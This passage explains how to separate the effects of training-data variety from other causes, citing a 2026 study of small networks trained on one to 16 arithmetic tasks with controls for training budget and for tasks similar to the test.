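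Separating these causes would require models of the same design and size, trained on data that differs only in variety. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) describes such controls for small networks trained on one to 16 arithmetic tasks. With a fixed training budget, doubling the number of tasks halves the training on each one, so the researchers also trained a 16-task version for twice as long. They trained other versions without the tasks most similar to the test, because a larger set might help only by including one of those tasks. For instance, if the test is to find the number before a given one, a larger set might help only because it includes subtraction.
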